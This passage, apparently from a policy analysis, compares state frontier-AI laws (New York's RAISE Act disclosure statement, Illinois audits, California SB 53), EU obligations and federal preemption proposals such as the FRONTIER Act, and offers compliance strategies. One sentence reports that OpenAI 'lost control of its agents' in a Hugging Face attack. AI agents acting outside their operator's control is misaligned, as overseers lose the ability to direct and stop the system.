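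| Summary of internal-use risk | The same quarterly assessment | A separate filing in each state |
| Disclosure statement | Much of the same company information | New York and Illinois only |
| Compliance audit | None | Illinois only |

A company can follow New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents everywhere in the United States. Illinois has the same deadline and, according to Mondaq, requires the report to go to both the emergency management agency and the Attorney General.

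#### New York's disclosure statement

From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, even in part, without a current disclosure statement. New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires the statement to list the company's names, its main address and New York offices, its owners, and three points of contact.

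A privately held company must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the previous five years. A publicly traded company must list only owners of 50% or more, so a laboratory that went public could stop naming most of its large investors. It would have to renew its statement early if the change was material. Otherwise, the statement lasts two years or until the model changes owners, whichever comes first.

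The developer must also pay a share of the scheme's running costs. After notice and a hearing, the state can charge $1,000 for each day that a statement is missing or contains false information. A full year would cost $365,000, which is trivial for these companies. But the Attorney General can separately seek up to $1 million when a large developer fails to send a required document. The state will also publish a list of companies that have filed, so a missing name would be easy to notice.

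New York's registration portal is already open. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must register by 1 January. The new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the Department of Financial Services, will supervise these companies. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the department's guidance sets quarterly deadlines for summaries of internal-use risk.

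New York may review a shared framework more closely than other states. The Paypers reports that a new research centre at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review the frameworks companies submit. On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Both are good reasons to write the shared framework to New York's standard.

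#### What stays separate for the EU

A model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk and below the states' threshold for a frontier model. Its developer needs a Model Report if it has signed the EU Code, but the three states do not require a transparency report for the model. A company that promised in its American framework to treat such models like frontier models would take on a duty that state law does not impose.

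EU rules also cover harmful manipulation, and the EU's AI Office receives material that the public never sees. A company can still run one set of tests and keep one evidence file, then prepare a full account for the AI Office and a public one for the states. The accounts can differ in detail but must not reach different conclusions about the same risk.

### One strict document, or a common core with annexes?

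A company could write one document that meets the strictest rule on every subject. Staff would have only one set of instructions, and nobody could accuse the company of telling regulators different things. The document would also be easier to keep up to date, because one revision would apply everywhere.

The drawback of using one set of documents is that a promise made for one regulator can become enforceable by another. Suppose a company tells the EU AI Office that outside evaluators will test every model for harmful manipulation, copies that promise into the framework it publishes for US states, and then releases a model without the test. The omission would not automatically breach the EU AI Act, but New York's Attorney General could seek a penalty because the company had failed to comply with "its own frontier AI framework".

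The company could argue that manipulation usually falls outside catastrophic risk, so the promise was never legally part of the framework. The state would reply that the company had published the whole document, including the promise, as its framework. No court has decided the point, so a careful company would avoid the dispute.

The alternative is a common core with local annexes. The core would contain the thresholds, safeguards and decision rules for catastrophic risk. An EU annex would cover manipulation and risk acceptance, a New York annex would cover registration, and an Illinois annex would set out how the auditor gets access to records. Each annex would name the law it is written for and state that it makes no commitment under any other law.

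Such a statement would help keep the commitments separate but could not guarantee it. An annex can be evidence in a jurisdiction where it isn't enforceable. If a company required two people to approve every export of model weights in Europe but only one in the United States, an American plaintiff could cite the European rule to show that the better precaution was feasible. Annexes should therefore differ only in their recipients, forms, deadlines and extra categories of risk. Safeguards against shared catastrophic risks belong in the core, since someone who gets help with a weapon in one country can use the weapon in another.

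New York's act also lets DIGIT share confidential incident reports and internal-use summaries with other government bodies. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes using an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel between states. Illinois audit summaries will be public, so California's Attorney General could learn from one that a company had broken the framework it uses in both states.

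A core document with annexes seems the better choice for a company that operates in both the United States and the EU. A company that operates only in the three states probably needs just a single framework with separate filings. OpenAI's framework already serves both California and the EU, so it is partway to being a single document.

The law firm Davis Polk (2026) recommends that companies reuse their California compliance work in New York and draw on industry standards and outside assessment to support a common defence across jurisdictions. Reusing the evidence makes sense, but companies still have to check each commitment against the law under which a regulator could enforce it.

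### When can federal rules replace state rules?

New York's act allows a federal rule to replace one state duty, the reporting of critical safety incidents. DIGIT may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its reporting requirements are at least substantially equivalent to New York's and it is intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. The federal rule does not have to require reports to New York.

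A developer that wants to use the federal rule must first declare that intent to DIGIT. It then complies with New York's reporting duty to the extent that it follows the federal rule, and it must send DIGIT a copy of each federal report when it files the report. Breaking the federal rule also violates New York's act. DIGIT must withdraw the designation if the federal rule no longer qualifies.

California's incident-reporting section has a similar clause, under which the Office of Emergency Services may make the designation. Neither clause lets a company replace its framework or transparency report with a federal document.

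Davis Polk notes that there is not yet a federal incident-reporting standard for a state to designate. Voluntary federal guidance could qualify in principle, because the New York clause expressly includes guidance. A company that declared its intent to follow that guidance would then face a state penalty for departing from it.

### The federal dispute in December 2026

Congress could override state laws, a step known as preemption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Since then, the Trump administration has tried to limit those laws by executive action.

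Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on 11 December 2025, told the Attorney General to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is challenging state AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). An executive order directs federal agencies and can't repeal a state law by itself, so the task force has to persuade a court that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with federal law.

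On 1 July 2026, the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. Under its reasoning, federal law would implicitly override a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. Courts sometimes find such a conflict, for example when a company can't obey both laws. The theory looks harder to apply to SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because a developer can publish a truthful safety framework without breaking the federal ban on deception. Courts also wouldn't have to follow the policy statement even if the FTC adopted it.

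Federal pressure can affect state laws without a court ruling. On 12 February, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to the majority leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considered it "unfixable". The bill, sponsored by Republican Doug Fiefia, had passed a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a narrower law in May, before any court had ruled on the lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI.

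#### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act in June. It included a three-year preemption of state laws on AI development, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On 23 July they introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925.

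Section 9(b) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would indefinitely bar states from adopting or enforcing rules that place "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. States could still apply general laws that don't target AI developers, regulate businesses that use AI, protect minors, and set rules for their own purchases and use of AI.

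The word "new" could mean obligations that a state adds after the act passes, or any obligation beyond those in federal law. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) supports the broader reading, because it names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets. The ban on enforcing laws, as well as adopting them, also supports that reading. But a court would interpret the statute itself and might give the summary little weight.

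New York's disclosure statement is a harder case. A list of owners and contacts isn't obviously information about catastrophic risk. However, the audit part of section 9 mentions registration as a condition of developing or releasing a model, and New York makes its statement such a condition. A developer could cite that passage to argue that the duty had ended. The general consumer-protection law that California is using against OpenAI would be more likely to survive, because it applies to all businesses.

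In place of the state duties, the bill would create similar federal ones, with some important differences:

- A large developer would be one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months.
- The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks and criteria for deciding when a change to a model or framework is large enough to require disclosure.
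- The theft of model weights or the loss of control of a model would be reportable even if nobody was hurt.
- Each day of a continuing violation would count separately, with a maximum penalty of $1 million a day.
- The largest developers would have to hire a licensed organisation to judge whether their safeguards were adequate, as well as having a yearly compliance audit.
- The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

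The reporting rule would probably have covered the Hugging Face attack, since OpenAI lost control of its agents. The penalties could also be much larger than California's. A company that left a required report unpublished for 100 days could face up to $100 million in penalties. State attorneys general who opted in to receive federal reports could sue under the federal law.

Because the bill and the state laws set different company thresholds, some developers would not have to publish a framework under either federal or state law. For example, a developer with $600 million in yearly revenue and $800 million in AI spending over three years is a large developer under the state laws. The bill would not require it to publish a framework, but section 9 would still stop the states from requiring one.

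#### Trahan's revision

On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a revised bill with "floor preemption", meaning the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. She had not published the full text by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes and that Trahan might proceed without him. The revision would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

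LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action on the original bill beyond referral to committees as of September. Unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January, a member will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, but any version will still need some Republican support. Their 56 Senate seats are short of the 60 votes usually needed to end debate on a bill, and they lack the two-thirds majorities needed to override a presidential veto.

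### What the sides want

**Industry.** Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) said at a Washington panel on 1 December that preemption "for its own sake" was not the aim. According to Keith, he wants a harmonised national approach and warned that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most. The CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. That estimate depends on the association's own assumptions and covers state AI laws in general. The small-business argument is weak for frontier laws, which place their main duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Rep. Obernolte makes a similar case against a patchwork of laws in his office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*.

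Fiefia told the same panel that states act as "laboratories of democracy" whose experiments give Congress examples to build on. In June he and 202 other state lawmakers signed a letter against the three-year freeze. He criticised the freeze again in December, though it was in the earlier draft and not in the FRONTIER Act as introduced. He would let the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and leave matters such as children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states. That division is closer to the FRONTIER Act than his opposition to preemption suggests, but he still plans to reintroduce his Utah bill. Hochul defends state action on the grounds that the Trump administration "continues to ignore the issue of AI safety".

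**Civil society.** Alan Butler, who leads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the authority to eliminate state laws. He wants Congress to match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve direct conflicts. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but judged it harmful overall because of its broad preemption. Nat Purser, who also had concerns about the draft, praised the July bill's narrower preemption and strong audits in a statement carried by Capitol Releases.

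A federal floor would address much of the civil-society criticism, but it would not give industry the uniform rule it wants, because states could keep adding stricter duties that companies would have to track.

### What can a company plan for?

None of the three panellists expected a comprehensive federal law within a year, so a company should prepare for the current state deadlines. The table shows what would change under other outcomes.

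| Outcome | Effect on state duties | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| Congress passes nothing | They continue | Register in New York by 1 January 2027 and prepare for the Illinois audit |
| A court blocks one state's law | That state can't enforce the blocked provisions | Follow the court order there and keep complying elsewhere |
| Congress passes section 9(b) as introduced | Most transparency, audit and incident duties probably end | Keep the framework and adapt the filings for the Commerce Department |
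| Congress adopts a federal floor | Stricter state rules survive | Meet the federal rule and keep the local annexes |

A company takes a legal risk if it misses a state deadline because of an executive order or a proposed policy statement. If a court later upheld the state law, the company could owe penalties for the time it had not complied.

Section 9(b) could also preempt state rules before the federal duties that replace them begin. The bill does not delay the ban on state rules, but it gives large developers at least a year to publish a federal framework. If the president signed it on 1 July 2027, the states might lose their powers that day, while the federal framework and the first audit engagement would not be due until 1 July 2028. A company that withdrew its framework in the meantime would soon have to publish another, and would still be liable under general consumer law for any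 false safety claims it had made.

Under a federal floor, the difficult question would be how to compare state and federal laws. California's 15-day incident deadline is weaker than a federal deadline of 72 hours and would presumably be preempted. The federal audit in the July bill checks only compliance with the framework, so the broader Illinois audit might remain in force. The results could differ if courts compared whole laws instead of individual rules. Until the revised text settles this, companies should list each state duty beside its nearest federal equivalent.

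Under every outcome, a company will need a specific framework, a complete report for each release, and a way to report incidents within 72 hours. The ownership information for New York's statement could also be used for the federal version, which has the same 5% and 50% thresholds but requires yearly renewal. An auditor's agreement should allow for a change in the governing law. The EU documents don't need such a provision, because Congress can't preempt the AI Act.
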